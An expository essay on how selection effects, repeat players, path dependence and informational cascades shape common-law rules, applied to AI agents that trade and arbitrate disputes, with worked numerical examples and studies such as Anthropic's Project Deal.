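Rubin doubts that organising always helps. The groups that now lobby legislatures for favours would use class actions to seek the same favours from courts, and their opponents would organise in response. The two sides could then spend heavily only to cancel each other out. Organisers also have interests of their own. Zywicki, in *The Rise and Fall of Efficiency in the Common Law*, recounts Rubin and Bailey's argument about the trade association of American injury lawyers. These lawyers bring lawsuits regularly, while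 an injured person rarely sues more than once, and they gain from more lawsuits and larger damages whether or not the resulting rules are efficient.

Zywicki's own explanation focuses on the courts instead of the litigants. The value of capturing a rule is roughly the wealth it transfers each year multiplied by the number of years it lasts. Zywicki argues that both numbers were low in early common-law courts because judges gave single precedents little weight, litigants could choose among competing courts, and people could often contract around a rule they disliked. Zywicki offers this as a supplement to Rubin's theory, and assumes for the sake of argument that the common law was once efficient and became less so.

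The late-delivery example shows how much the weight of precedent could matter. If a ruling governed only the seller's next ten deals, the seller would have 40 at stake instead of 400, and would challenge the good rule only if a trial cost each side less than about 8, instead of 98. Competition between courts is a less certain protection, because somebody has to choose the court. A seller who writes the standard contract can also name the arbitrator, and an arbitrator who wants more work has a reason to please the seller.

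### Better and worse agents in one market

A party can also be at a disadvantage because its agent bargains badly. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured this with real belongings. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees and gave each a $100 budget. Claude, its AI model, interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their answers became their agents' instructions. The agents posted items, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting anyone.

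Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real: people exchanged the goods after their agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

The evidence on unequal agents comes mainly from the two mixed markets, whose deals nobody carried out. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are sizeable relative to the median price of $12. In one case, the same seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic cautions that it did not assign the trades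 themselves at random, so the price estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

The participants barely noticed the difference. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that a deal favoured neither side, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. By then they had seen their results from all four markets, but they didn't know how the markets differed. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

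### When lopsided prices become the record

If later agents learned the going rate from deals like these, the gap between agents could distort that rate, depending on who has the weak ones. If weak agents were spread evenly between buyers and sellers, sellers with weak agents would pull recorded prices down by about as much as buyers with weak agents pushed them up. The average price would then hardly move, although people with weak agents would still get worse deals.

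In many markets, the weak agents will probably be on one side. A large retailer might pay for a strong model, for example, while its customers use whatever is free. If 60 per cent of buyers had weak agents and each overpaid by $2.45 for a $12 item, the average recorded price would be $1.47, or about 12 per cent, too high. A later buyer with an excellent agent might then start from the inflated price because it would look normal in the record. If buyers with weak agents overpaid again relative to that price, it would rise further, until rival sellers undercut it or buyers walked away.

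This is an inference, because Anthropic's four markets ran independently and no agent learned from an earlier round. If it is right, disputes would do little to correct the problem. People who think a deal was fair don't complain, so their deals never reach an arbitrator. A price that is $1.47 too high also mostly moves money from buyers to sellers, so even if a buyer noticed, there would be none of the waste that drives Rubin's litigants to court.

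### A provider on both sides of the deal

A stronger model doesn't always get the better share. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer who alone knew the demand for a product bargained with a seller over quantity and payment. More capable models created more value and made fewer blunders. The weakest tier accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the strongest tier never did.

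But a model's provider predicted who got the larger share more reliably than its capability did. When a model bargained against a copy of itself, buyers got an average of 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27 per cent as a seller against other providers' models. The experimenters also told each side how patient to be, and that instruction mattered even more, accounting for 90 per cent of the variation in shares that the design could explain.

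These results make a record of deals weaker evidence of what is fair. Buyers might settle on 40 per cent in a market that ran entirely on one provider's models, and on 70 per cent in an identical market that ran on another provider's. Each record would look like a stable custom, even though the difference came from how the two companies had trained their models.

A provider whose models serve both sides therefore has some of the influence of a repeat player. That influence could be benign. Rubin's car insurers favour efficient rules because they are as likely to cover the victim as the driver, and a provider that serves buyers and sellers equally may likewise have little reason to favour either. The provider is also unusually well placed to spot a lopsided pattern. Anthropic found the gap in Project Deal because it could compare both sides of every trade, which no single participant could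 do.

The comparison with insurers is weak in one respect, however, because an insurer pays for accidents, while a provider doesn't pay for late parts. A provider loses money from a wasteful rule only if customers leave or make fewer deals, and customers may not notice the waste. It can also profit from inequality by charging more for a better agent. By Anthropic's estimates, upgrading only the buyer's agent from Haiku to Opus saves the buyer $2.45 on an item. Upgrading both agents changes the price by just 23 cents, so both sides could pay for an upgrade and end up with almost the same price.

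On some questions the provider would be an ordinary repeat player. One is whether an agent's principal or its provider bears the loss when the agent accepts a contract that loses money. Most users would face that question once, while the provider would face it in every such dispute and would usually have written the terms of service. By Galanter's reasoning, the provider should settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the rest. Large companies that run thousands of agents would have enough at stake, and the lawyers, to resist. Individual users might benefit from the precedents those companies won if the same terms applied to both.

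## What does a record of disputes leave out?

Repeat players can deliberately distort a record of rulings by settling the cases that might go badly for them. But the record would be unrepresentative even if everyone cared only about their current dispute, because the disputes people settle differ from the ones they pursue to a ruling. This is a selection effect, a distortion that occurs when the observed cases are not typical of all cases.

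### Why the clear cases disappear

*The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) is the classic analysis of which disputes go to trial. Suppose a buyer claims 1,000 for late parts. A trial would cost each side 120 and settling would cost each side 20. The buyer thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, so it expects 700 − 120 = 580 from a trial. Since settling costs it 20, it will accept no less than 600. The seller thinks the buyer's chance is 40 per cent, so it expects to lose 400 + 120 = 520 at trial. Since settling costs it 20 too, it will offer no more than 500. No sum satisfies both, so they go to trial.

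In general, let *P* be the plaintiff's estimate of its own chance, *D* the defendant's estimate of the same chance, and *J* the sum at stake. The plaintiff will accept no less than *PJ*, minus its trial cost, plus its settlement cost. The defendant will pay no more than *DJ*, plus its trial cost, minus its settlement cost. A trial follows if the plaintiff's minimum is above the defendant's maximum. If *C* is the two sides' combined cost of a trial and *S* their combined cost of settling, this rearranges to:

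*P* − *D* > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

In the example, *C* − *S* is 200 and *J* is 1,000, so the two estimates have to differ by more than 20 percentage points.

Gaps that large occur mostly in close cases. Suppose a seller is liable if it caused more than ten days of delay. Both sides know the rule, but neither knows exactly how much of the delay was the seller's fault and how much the port's. Each side's estimate is typically off by about a day. A buyer who estimates ten days puts its chance of winning at 50 per cent, while a seller who estimates nine puts the buyer's chance at 16 per cent. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial.

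Now suppose the estimates are eight days and seven days. The parties still disagree by one day, but the buyer puts its chance of winning at about 2 per cent and the seller puts the buyer's chance at 0.1 per cent, so they settle. Klerman and Lee use the same percentages in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* to show why most disputes that go to trial are near the legal line.

Because trials cluster around the line, about half of them fall on each side of it. Suppose delays range evenly from 0 to 20 days. If every dispute went to trial, buyers would win half of them under a ten-day limit and three quarters under a five-day limit. But under the five-day limit, the disputes that reach trial cluster around five days, and buyers still win about half, so someone who saw only the win rate couldn't tell which limit was in force.

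An agent that read the facts of each case could do better. It would see that the disputes cluster around ten days and could locate the limit quite precisely, but it would learn very little about ordinary deliveries.

The win rate reaches exactly half only in the limit, as both sides' predictions become perfect. *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* (Lee and Klerman, 2016) proved this more than thirty years after the original article. At that limit, no cases go to trial. Judges dispose of many cases without a trial, but Priest and Klein inferred from an American trial rate of about 1 per cent that the other 99 per cent of cases had settled, and so thought that American courts were close to the limit. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two thirds, and say it is often 20 per cent or lower elsewhere.

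AI agents that share a model and a case record might come closer to the limit than people do. The few rulings they produced would then mostly be close calls. An agent that learned only from those rulings might think the rule was very uncertain, even if it was clear in 99 deals out of 100.

### When one side knows more

Priest and Klein assumed that the two sides are about equally well informed. In Shavell's model in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible* (1996), one side knows more, and plaintiffs' win rate at trial can take any value.

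Suppose half of all late-delivery claims are weak, with a 20 per cent chance of success, and half are strong, with an 80 per cent chance. Each claim is for 1,000, a trial costs each side 100, and settling is free. The seller knows which kind of claim it faces because it knows what its carrier did. The buyer doesn't know and makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand.

The buyer's best demand is 900. A seller facing a strong claim expects to lose 900 at trial (800 in damages and 100 in costs), so it pays. A seller facing a weak claim expects to lose only 300, so it refuses. Only the weak claims go to trial, and buyers win 20 per cent of them.

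If the buyer knows how strong the claim is and the seller makes the offer, the result reverses. The seller offers 100, buyers with weak claims accept, and those with strong claims refuse. Buyers now win 80 per cent of trials. The claims, the law and the judges are the same as before, but this record makes sellers look careless, while the earlier one made them look almost blameless.

Gelbach (2016), in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff’s Win Rate*, showed that plaintiffs' win rate at trial can take any value even when both sides predict outcomes very accurately. Suppose the parties agree about nearly every dispute and settle it, and go to trial only in the few where each side is sure it will win. The win rate then depends on which side tends to be mistaken in those few disputes.

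### Law that leans toward the informed side

Hylton (2005), in *Information, Litigation, and Common Law Evolution*, used this kind of selection to explain how the law can come to favour one side even when judges are unbiased. The legal historian Morton Horwitz had argued that American judges shaped the law of negligence in the early nineteenth century to subsidise the railroads. Hylton's alternative explanation is that injured people often couldn't tell whether a railroad had been careless, while the railroad could. Careless railroads tended to settle, and careful ones tended to fight and win. Court decisions therefore came disproportionately from cases where the railroad had done nothing wrong, so courts appeared to favour railroads.

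Hylton thinks something similar happened in medicine. A doctor who knows the treatment was sound will defend it in court, so the case law contains many descriptions of acceptable treatment. Courts now judge doctors mainly by the customs of their profession, and Hylton suggests that this rule may have grown out of those rulings.

In figures that Hylton cites, plaintiffs won 57 per cent of product-liability cases based on a contract, such as a warranty, but only 25 per cent of those based on tort, the law of wrongful harm. The manufacturer usually knows more than the customer about whether its design was careless, but has no such advantage in reading a warranty. If manufacturers won simply because they had more at stake, they should do well in both kinds of case. The gap suggests that better information helped them win the tort cases, although nobody measured what each side knew.

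A record of rulings on late deliveries could be skewed in the same way. Sellers' agents know which carrier they booked and how it performed, so they would settle the disputes where they had been careless and contest the rest. The rulings would then mostly describe carriers that were good enough, and a later agent might conclude that almost any carrier will do.

Hylton sees some good in this process, because a party that is both well informed and in the right has useful information about which precautions are reasonable, and its cases put that information into the law. But Hylton finds no clear trend toward efficient rules, partly because a party can also have better information about the judge's prejudices. That advantage should fade as the other side learns from its defeats, though litigants with only one case may never get enough experience. If an AI arbitrator ran on a publicly available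 model, both sides could rehearse their arguments on it first, which would remove much of the advantage, but the advantage could last if only one side had access.

### Can a learner correct the record?

Selection is harder to correct because it doesn't always work in the same direction. Klerman and Lee describe a study in which medical experts reviewed malpractice claims. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10 per cent went to trial, compared with 23 per cent of those that didn't, so trials overrepresented doctors who had done nothing wrong.

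Thirteenth-century criminal prosecutions brought by private individuals show the opposite. For a time, judges had juries give a verdict even when the parties had already settled. Juries found the defendant guilty in 37 per cent of the settled cases and 82 per cent of the unsettled ones, so the unsettled cases overrepresented guilty defendants.

Some evidence also suggests little or no selection. Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, found that the average settlement in New York data was very close to the average judgment, but they add that models with selection effects could produce the same pattern. By contrast, Waldfogel (1993), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, inferred that tried cases are unrepresentative of filed cases.

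*Changes* in the win rate might still reveal changes in the law. Klerman and Lee proved that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs' win rate at trial rises when a rule becomes more favourable to them. Gelbach calls this "unduly optimistic", because the conditions are hard to check and the win rate can move in the opposite direction.

For example, suppose sellers know how strong each claim is and buyers don't. A third of claims have a 20 per cent chance of success, a third have 50 per cent and a third have 80 per cent, with the same stakes and costs as before. Buyers do best by demanding 900, which only sellers facing the strongest claims accept. The other claims go to trial, and buyers win 35 per cent of them.

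Now suppose the law changes in buyers' favour and turns three quarters of the weakest claims into middling ones. Middling claims are now so common that buyers do better to demand 600, which sellers facing those claims will also pay. Only the weakest claims still go to trial. Across all claims, the average chance of success has risen from 50 to 57.5 per cent, but the win rate at trial has fallen from 35 to 20 per cent. An agent that tracked the win rate would conclude that the law had turned against buyers.

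In practice, win rates seem to carry some information. Klerman and Lee cite a study of employment discrimination cases that found plaintiffs won less often during recessions, when people with weaker claims were probably more willing to sue. If selection had cancelled out every change in claim quality, the win rate would have stayed the same. But this is a single study, and an agent would need to know something about the settled disputes before it could trust a trend in the rulings.

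### A well-meaning arbitrator with the wrong evidence

Even if an arbitrator could correct for all this, it would still need to know how a different rule would work. Gillian Hadfield's 1992 objection to the efficiency hypothesis is mainly that courts lack this knowledge, because they learn only from people whose activities brought them into dispute under the existing rule. As Rubin summarises the argument, judges therefore can't move the law toward efficiency even if they want to.

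The late-delivery example shows how this could happen. Suppose sellers are liable. In 90 deals out of 100, the better carrier costs 4, so sellers book it and the parts arrive on time. The other ten deliveries go to remote places, where the better carrier costs 12. For these, sellers use the ordinary carrier, because the expected loss from lateness is only 10. All the late deliveries, and so all the disputes, come from these ten deals.

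An arbitrator who wants the cheapest rule examines the disputes. In every one, prevention would have cost the seller 12, while keeping spare parts would have cost the buyer 7. The arbitrator therefore decides that buyers should bear the loss.

| Rule | Cost of the 90 ordinary deals | Cost of the 10 remote deals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller is liable | 360 | 100 | 460 |
| Buyer bears the loss | 630 | 70 | 700 |
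| Seller is liable, except for remote deliveries | 360 | 70 | 430 |

The arbitrator reasoned correctly about every case it saw, but it raised the total cost by 240. It could have cut the cost by 30 by making an exception for remote deliveries instead. But it would have had to know about the 90 deals in which nothing went wrong to know that remote deliveries needed one.

The figure of 7 would also be hard to verify. Buyers have little reason to keep spares as long as sellers are liable, so the arbitrator would have to rely on estimates from parties with an interest in the answer.

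Barzel (2000), in *Dispute and Its Resolution*, agrees that judges see a biased sample and are unlikely to be the source of efficiency, but argues that this selection still improves contract law. People go to court where the law is unclear. Once a ruling settles the point, others with the same problem can rely on it and avoid a trial, so courts tend to settle the points that traders most need settled. This is a good reason to expect the law to become clearer. Clear rights also make it easier to bargain around a bad rule, but if nobody does so, a clear rule that buyers bear the loss still costs 700.

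### Which disputes would one proposed system record?

The draft *Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol* (ADRP; Stone, 2026) shows what a dispute record for AI agents might leave out. It sets out how businesses could resolve disputes over deals between their agents. The draft is a proposal from one company, SwarmSync.AI, and not an adopted standard. Stone submitted it in September 2026 as an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months.

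The plan includes a "precedent corpus", which would store every signed ruling and index it by order template, kind of claim, verdict, arbitrator and time. Later arbitrators would have to search for rulings on similar templates and either cite them or explain how their own case differs. In the first version, they could look up rulings only by a digital fingerprint, so they might miss a relevant ruling on a slightly different template. Tools that find similar cases would come later.

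Many problems would never produce a ruling to store:

| What happens | Why the corpus gets no ruling |
|---|---|
| A deal in the lowest tier goes wrong | These deals settle instantly and have no period for disputes |
| The buyer does nothing | Silence can count as approval, after 72 hours in the middle tier or 14 days in the top tier |
| An agent notices a problem but its principal ignores the warning | Only principals, or delegates they have authorised, may file, and the agent's warning expires |
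| An agent exceeds its authority | Code decides the dispute, and the draft forbids arbitration |
| The filer withdraws early | The dispute ends, and the filer gets back 75 per cent of the fee |
| A consumer complains, or the deal crosses a border | The first version covers only deals between US businesses |

The filing fee keeps more disputes out of the record. It is 10 per cent of the deal's value, with a minimum of $1 in the middle tier and $50 in the top tier. Filers who win get the fee back. Those who lose forfeit half of it if they brought new evidence, and all of it if their claim was frivolous.

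Suppose a filer who loses forfeits the whole fee. The fee on a $100 deal is $10, so filing for a full refund is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above one in eleven. On a $2 deal, the $1 minimum fee raises that threshold to one in three. The fee depends on the size of the deal, not the size of the loss. If the parts in a $100 delivery are worth $5 less than promised, the buyer still pays $10 to complain and needs to be more than two thirds sure of winning.

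The time a principal spends filing a dispute may matter more than the fee. If filing takes ten minutes and the principal's time is worth $30 an hour, an $8 refund with a 60 per cent chance of success isn't worth pursuing. The record would therefore contain mostly large failures, though a $5 shortfall on each of a thousand deals does more damage than one ruined $1,000 order.

A record of disputes would leave out unfair prices, because a buyer whose weak agent overpaid would have no claim to file. The draft gives arbitrators only four kinds of claim: the goods fail the agreed checks, the order was ambiguous, the delivery was late, or the goods are unfit for their purpose.

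Stone also suggests limiting each principal's filings to 0.5 per cent of its deals over the past 30 days, to stop wealthy traders from harassing others. A company with 100,000 deals could file 500 disputes, but under a strict reading, anyone with fewer than 200 deals couldn't file any. An operator would presumably round up, but frequent traders could still file far more disputes than others.

The disputes that get through would include many close calls. Stone cites data from Kleros, a decentralised arbitration service, where about 40 per cent of cases depend on an ambiguous specification. In the draft's worked example of such a case, an agent spends $250 on a hotel room in Portland, Maine, when its principal wanted Portland, Oregon, but had written only "Portland". A panel returns $175 to the buyer and gives the hotel $75. Later arbitrators would have to cite the ruling or explain why it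 didn't apply whenever an order was similarly vague about location.

The panel would know little about how to prevent such mistakes. Asking "which Portland?" might take the buyer's agent almost no effort, and most agents might already ask. But an agent that asked would book the right city, so its booking would never appear in the corpus. Under the ruling, the hotel must also refund most of the price for a mistake the buyer's own agent made, which may be a poor rule for future bookings.

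Stone lists the growth of the corpus as an open question and calls for reconsidering the plan if arbitrators have searched the corpus fewer than 100 times by the third month of a trial run.

### What fuller logs could add

An AI market could, however, keep a much fuller record than any court. Human traders rarely write down why they walked away from a deal, and legal researchers seldom learn much about settled cases. Agents can save every message, quote and delivery report at little cost. Stone's protocol already relies on tamper-evident logs of what agents did, and it keeps agents' expired warnings in an audit log. An operator could build a record from these logs as well as from the rulings.

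That would solve part of Hadfield's problem. In the remote-delivery example, the arbitrator could look up the 90 ordinary deals and see that the better carrier usually costs 4. Agents could also collect evidence about rules that aren't in force. A buyer's agent could ask for the price of spare parts even when the seller is liable, since getting an extra quote takes almost no effort.

Logs of abandoned negotiations would help too. Suppose sellers propose a harsh cancellation clause in 100 negotiations, and 60 buyers walk away while 40 accept. A later agent that saw only the completed deals would find the clause in all 40 and might take it for standard practice. With the full logs, it could see that most buyers refused the clause.

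But a full log is useful only if later agents can see it and interpret it correctly. Businesses may not want competitors' agents to see their costs or failed negotiations. Agents could also misinterpret a lack of complaints. Suppose 100 of 1,000 deliveries are late and only five buyers file a dispute. An agent that assumes every buyer who didn't complain was satisfied would count 995 satisfactory deliveries when there were 900. It would be better to record those 995 as "no complaint", and an operator could check a random sample of them.

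Even a complete log would omit people who never entered the market. For example, a small workshop might gain 6 from buying a part at the current price if it arrived on time. When buyers bear the loss from lateness, the workshop would have to spend 7 to protect itself, so it doesn't buy. If the seller were liable and raised the price by 5, the workshop and the seller would each gain 1. The bad rule therefore prevents a deal worth 2, in addition to wasting 3 on each ordinary deal that goes ahead. No agent would have a log of the lost deal, because the workshop never asked for a quote.

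## Can an early bad ruling become permanent?

A system of precedent requires later decision-makers to give weight to an incomplete record, which does more harm than if they treated it with suspicion. In the late-delivery example, the first arbitrator left the loss with the buyer. If that was a mistake, later arbitrators may correct it, or they may repeat it until nobody remembers that the first arbitrator could have ruled differently.

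Economists call a process path-dependent if its final outcome depends on the order of early events. According to an encyclopedia entry on FindLaw, such a process settles into one of several stable states, whereas a chaotic system is also sensitive to small early events but never settles. Lock-in occurs when a rule persists after a better one is available, because switching is difficult or nobody tests the alternative.

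### How history constrains the law

In *Path Dependence in the Law*, Hathaway finds three forms of path dependence in the common law. Under increasing returns, each decision makes another decision of the same kind more likely. Under evolutionary path dependence, the law stays much the same for long periods and then changes suddenly, within limits set by its history. Under sequencing path dependence, the result depends on the order in which courts face the alternatives.

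A simple copying process shows how increasing returns magnify early rulings. Suppose the record holds one ruling for sellers and one for buyers. Each new arbitrator picks a past ruling at random, copies it, and adds the copy to the record. The sellers' share of the rulings eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. If the first copy favours sellers, they have a 75 per cent chance of ending up with the majority. If the record had started with 50 rulings for each side, one more ruling for sellers would have raised their chance only to about 54 per cent.

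If each arbitrator reads three random past rulings and follows the majority, the record becomes more lopsided. When 60 per cent of past rulings favour sellers, the next ruling has a 65 per cent chance of favouring them too. When 90 per cent do, the chance is 97 per cent. Eventually nearly all the rulings favour one side, and luck in the early rulings largely determines which side.

Long periods of stability have several causes. Bell, in *Path Dependence and Legal Development*, argues that a legal approach is harder to change when more of the law depends on it. If insurance terms, price lists and rules on damages all assume that buyers bear the losses from late delivery, an arbitrator who changes that rule unsettles the rest. Clark and Patty (2017) add that answering one legal question often raises a harder one. For example, making sellers liable for late delivery would raise the question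 of who pays when a port closes. A judge may therefore put off a question even when its answer is obvious. Unrelated questions can also raise the same follow-up question, so it may make sense to answer several of them together, which causes change to come in bursts.

The order of cases can matter even if nobody's opinion ever changes. Suppose three arbitrators sit together and rank three possible rules:

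| Arbitrator | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Seller liable | Split the loss | Buyer bears the loss |
| B | Split the loss | Buyer bears the loss | Seller liable |
| C | Buyer bears the loss | Seller liable | Split the loss |

The parties to each dispute argue for two of the rules, the panel chooses between them by majority vote, and precedent prevents it from reviving a rule it has rejected. Suppose the first dispute is between seller liability and leaving the loss with the buyer. B and C reject seller liability. When someone later proposes splitting the loss, A and B agree, and that becomes the permanent rule. If the first dispute is instead between seller liability and splitting the loss, A and C choose seller liability, and B and C later replace it with leaving the loss with the buyer. If the first dispute is between splitting the loss and leaving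 it with the buyer, the seller ends up permanently liable.

### When is lock-in a mistake that somebody could fix?

The economists W. Brian Arthur and Paul David made increasing returns famous in the 1980s through their work on competing technologies. Arthur identified several sources of these returns. People who have paid to set up one system don't want to pay again, they get better at using it with practice, they benefit from using what others use, and they choose the system they expect to become standard. David's best-known example was the QWERTY keyboard. He argued that it stayed in use after a better layout appeared because typists had learned it and offices had bought QWERTY machines.

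Contract terms can work the same way. *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting* (Kahan and Klausner, 1996) discusses how learning and network effects, behavioural biases, and conflicts of interest between companies and those who act for them can lead to standard terms. For instance, a lawyer who copies the usual clause is unlikely to get the blame if it turns out badly.

Suppose a new clause makes sellers liable for lateness and so saves 3 per deal, but for the first 20 deals it also costs an extra 5 because nobody knows how an arbitrator will read it. Each of the first 20 pairs of traders would lose 2, or 40 in all, and the next 180 pairs would together gain 540. Each pair would therefore rather let others use the clause first, even though they would all like it to become standard.

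Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied to Arthur and David that most path dependence is not an error in any useful sense. Early events sometimes select between two equally good options, which does no harm. Sometimes people make a reasonable choice with the information they have and regret it later, when switching is no longer worthwhile. There is a mistake to correct only if people knew enough to achieve something better and doing so would have been worthwhile. Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed David's keyboard example, because much of the evidence that the rival keyboard was better came from its inventor.

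By their standard, the missing clause is an error only if somebody could profit by getting it adopted. A marketplace operator that charged a fee on every deal might pay each of the first 20 pairs 2 to adopt it. The operator would recover the 40 if its fees captured a tenth of the later gain. This reply works well when somebody owns the better alternative, as a company may own a technology. It is weaker for legal rules, which are public goods that nobody owns.

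Differences between countries don't show whether bad rulings become permanent either. Garoupa and Gómez Ligüerre (2012), in *The Evolution of the Common Law and Efficiency*, point out that common law jurisdictions still differ on important doctrines, which is hard to explain if they are all moving toward the same efficient rules. These differences could be locked-in mistakes, but they could also arise because local conditions differ or because there is more than one efficient rule.

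### How sensible deciders can copy a mistake

A bad rule can lock in even when switching is free and every decider wants the right answer. Suppose arbitrators decide one after another between two rules, each equally likely to be the good one. Each arbitrator has private evidence that points to the good rule 70 per cent of the time, and can see the earlier rulings but not the reasons for them. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) analyses this kind of situation.

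The first arbitrator follows its own evidence and is wrong 30 per cent of the time. If the second arbitrator's evidence agrees with the first ruling, it rules the same way. If its evidence disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that the second arbitrator tosses a coin to decide.

If the first two rulings agree, the third arbitrator should follow them whatever its own evidence suggests. The two rulings together make the odds about 3 to 1 that they are right, and contrary evidence reduces those odds only to about 1.3 to 1. (The second ruling counts for less than the first because it may have been a coin toss.) The third ruling therefore gives the fourth arbitrator no new evidence, so the fourth should follow the first two rulings as well. This is an informational cascade, in which each arbitrator rationally ignores its own evidence and follows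 the earlier rulings.

If the first two rulings disagree, they cancel out and the third arbitrator starts afresh. The chances for the first two rulings are therefore:

- both wrong: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195
- both right: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595
- one of each: 0.21

Since a split only restarts the process, the chance that a line of cases eventually locks onto the wrong rule is 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25 per cent. After four rulings, 96 per cent of lines are already in a cascade, on either the right rule or the wrong one.

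The coin toss affects the result. If arbitrators with evenly balanced evidence always followed their own evidence instead of tossing a coin, the first two would both be wrong 9 per cent of the time and both right 49 per cent of the time. The chance of locking onto the wrong rule would then be 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16 per cent.

Even so, a long line of cases contains far less information than it seems to. With the coin toss, a thousand unanimous rulings are wrong 25 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than a single arbitrator. If 11 arbitrators decided independently and took a majority vote, they would be wrong about 8 per cent of the time, and with 101 arbitrators the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 votes.

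*Stampede to Judgment* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1999) applies similar reasoning to American appeals courts. In the model, each court has private information about how the Supreme Court would interpret the law and can see what other appeals courts have decided. Later courts rely more and more on earlier decisions and less on their own information. The paper gives the example of a legal provision that six appeals courts upheld before the Supreme Court struck it down. If six courts each had a 30 per cent chance of error and decided independently, they would all be wrong about once in 1,400 times. In the cascade above, the first six would all be wrong almost one time in five.

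In the model, however, an appeals court gets the answer "right" when it predicts how the Supreme Court would rule. If the Supreme Court preferred an inefficient rule, correct predictions by the appeals courts would do more harm than wrong ones.

### What can break a cascade?

The legal scholar Eric Talley argued that courts rarely meet the conditions for a cascade, partly because judges publish opinions. A later judge who can see that an earlier one had doubts, or never examined the question, need not assume the ruling was right. Bikhchandani and colleagues likewise find that when people can see their predecessors' evidence as well as their actions, a long enough run of contrary evidence reverses a mistake.

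Written reasons help only if they reveal what the decider found, and a busy judge may pay less attention to them than to who won. An AI arbitrator could also write a fluent defence of a rule it had merely copied, which later arbitrators might mistake for a fresh examination. Recording which rule the arbitrator would have chosen without the precedent would be more useful, because evidence would then keep accumulating even while every ruling came out the same way.

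A higher court can end a cascade with one decision, but only if it takes the case. *Actors in the Judicial Process* reports that losing parties take fewer than 15 per cent of appeals court decisions to the US Supreme Court, which hears less than 2 per cent of the cases it receives. Together, these figures mean that the Court reviews fewer than 3 in 1,000 appeals court decisions. Review is more likely when lower courts disagree, but a cascade makes them agree. Daughety and Reinganum point out that a shared mistake may therefore survive unreviewed.

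Fresh public evidence can break a cascade. Suppose a study that is right 80 per cent of the time supports the other rule. Its odds of 4 to 1 outweigh the 3 to 1 that the cascade rests on, so the next arbitrator has reason to use its own evidence again. This is true however long the cascade has lasted, because the later rulings added no evidence, but the arbitrator has to realise that. If it took ten unanimous rulings for ten independent opinions, it would put the odds at about 4,800 to 1 in their favour and dismiss the study.

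Arbitrators that run on the same AI model may repeat a bad ruling without copying one another. If the model misreads a certain kind of evidence, a hundred copies of it will make the same mistake independently, so hiding the earlier rulings from them won't help.

### Replacing a rule or adding a fact to it

In *Overruling and the instability of law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007), some judges favour one side, whereas everyone in a cascade wants the right answer. Changing the law also takes a judge effort, because it means investigating more facts, writing more, persuading colleagues and risking criticism.

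Their example is a dog that bites someone while off its leash. The judge scores the dog's aggressiveness from 0 to 1, and the legal rule sets a threshold above which the owner is liable. Suppose that leashing a dog needlessly is as bad a mistake as failing to leash one that needs it. The best threshold is then 0.5. Suppose also that judges who favour victims want the threshold at 0.25 and judges who favour owners want it at 0.75.

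A judge overrules a precedent if the square of the distance between the existing line and the judge's preferred one is at least 2*k*, where *k* is the cost of overruling. With these numbers, the law can behave in three ways:

| Cost of overruling (*k*) | What happens to the law |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.03 | Every judge replaces any line that differs from their own |
| Between about 0.03 and 0.125 | Biased judges overrule each other, but nobody overrules an unbiased judge, and unbiased judges overrule nobody |
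| Above 0.125 | The first ruling is permanent |

If half the judges are unbiased and the rest are evenly divided, the best line is in force half the time on average in every row. When overruling is hard, half of all jurisdictions keep the best line forever and the others keep a bad one. When it is easy, each jurisdiction has the best line about half the time. Gennaioli and Shleifer prove that overruling brings no average improvement in their model, because a biased judge is as willing to overrule a good precedent as an unbiased judge is to overrule a bad one. More extreme biases make the law more volatile and less efficient.

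Selective litigation doesn't solve the problem. Litigants who know which way the court leans will attack an efficient rule whenever a sympathetic court is sitting. And if the next court may reverse any victory, Rubin's repeat players give less weight to future deals, so good rules face as many challenges as bad ones.

Overruling leads to the best line if unbiased judges find it easier than biased ones do, perhaps because they are more skilled and their colleagues respect them more. Suppose the effort of overruling is 0.02 for unbiased judges and 0.05 for biased ones. Unbiased judges will then replace a line at 0.25 or 0.75 with the best one, and biased judges won't find it worth moving back. Even a few unbiased judges are enough. But if the biased judges want lines at 0.1 and 0.9, they will overrule the best line too, and the law will keep changing. Gennaioli and Shleifer also think that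 in some areas of law, the most biased judges are the most eager to change it.

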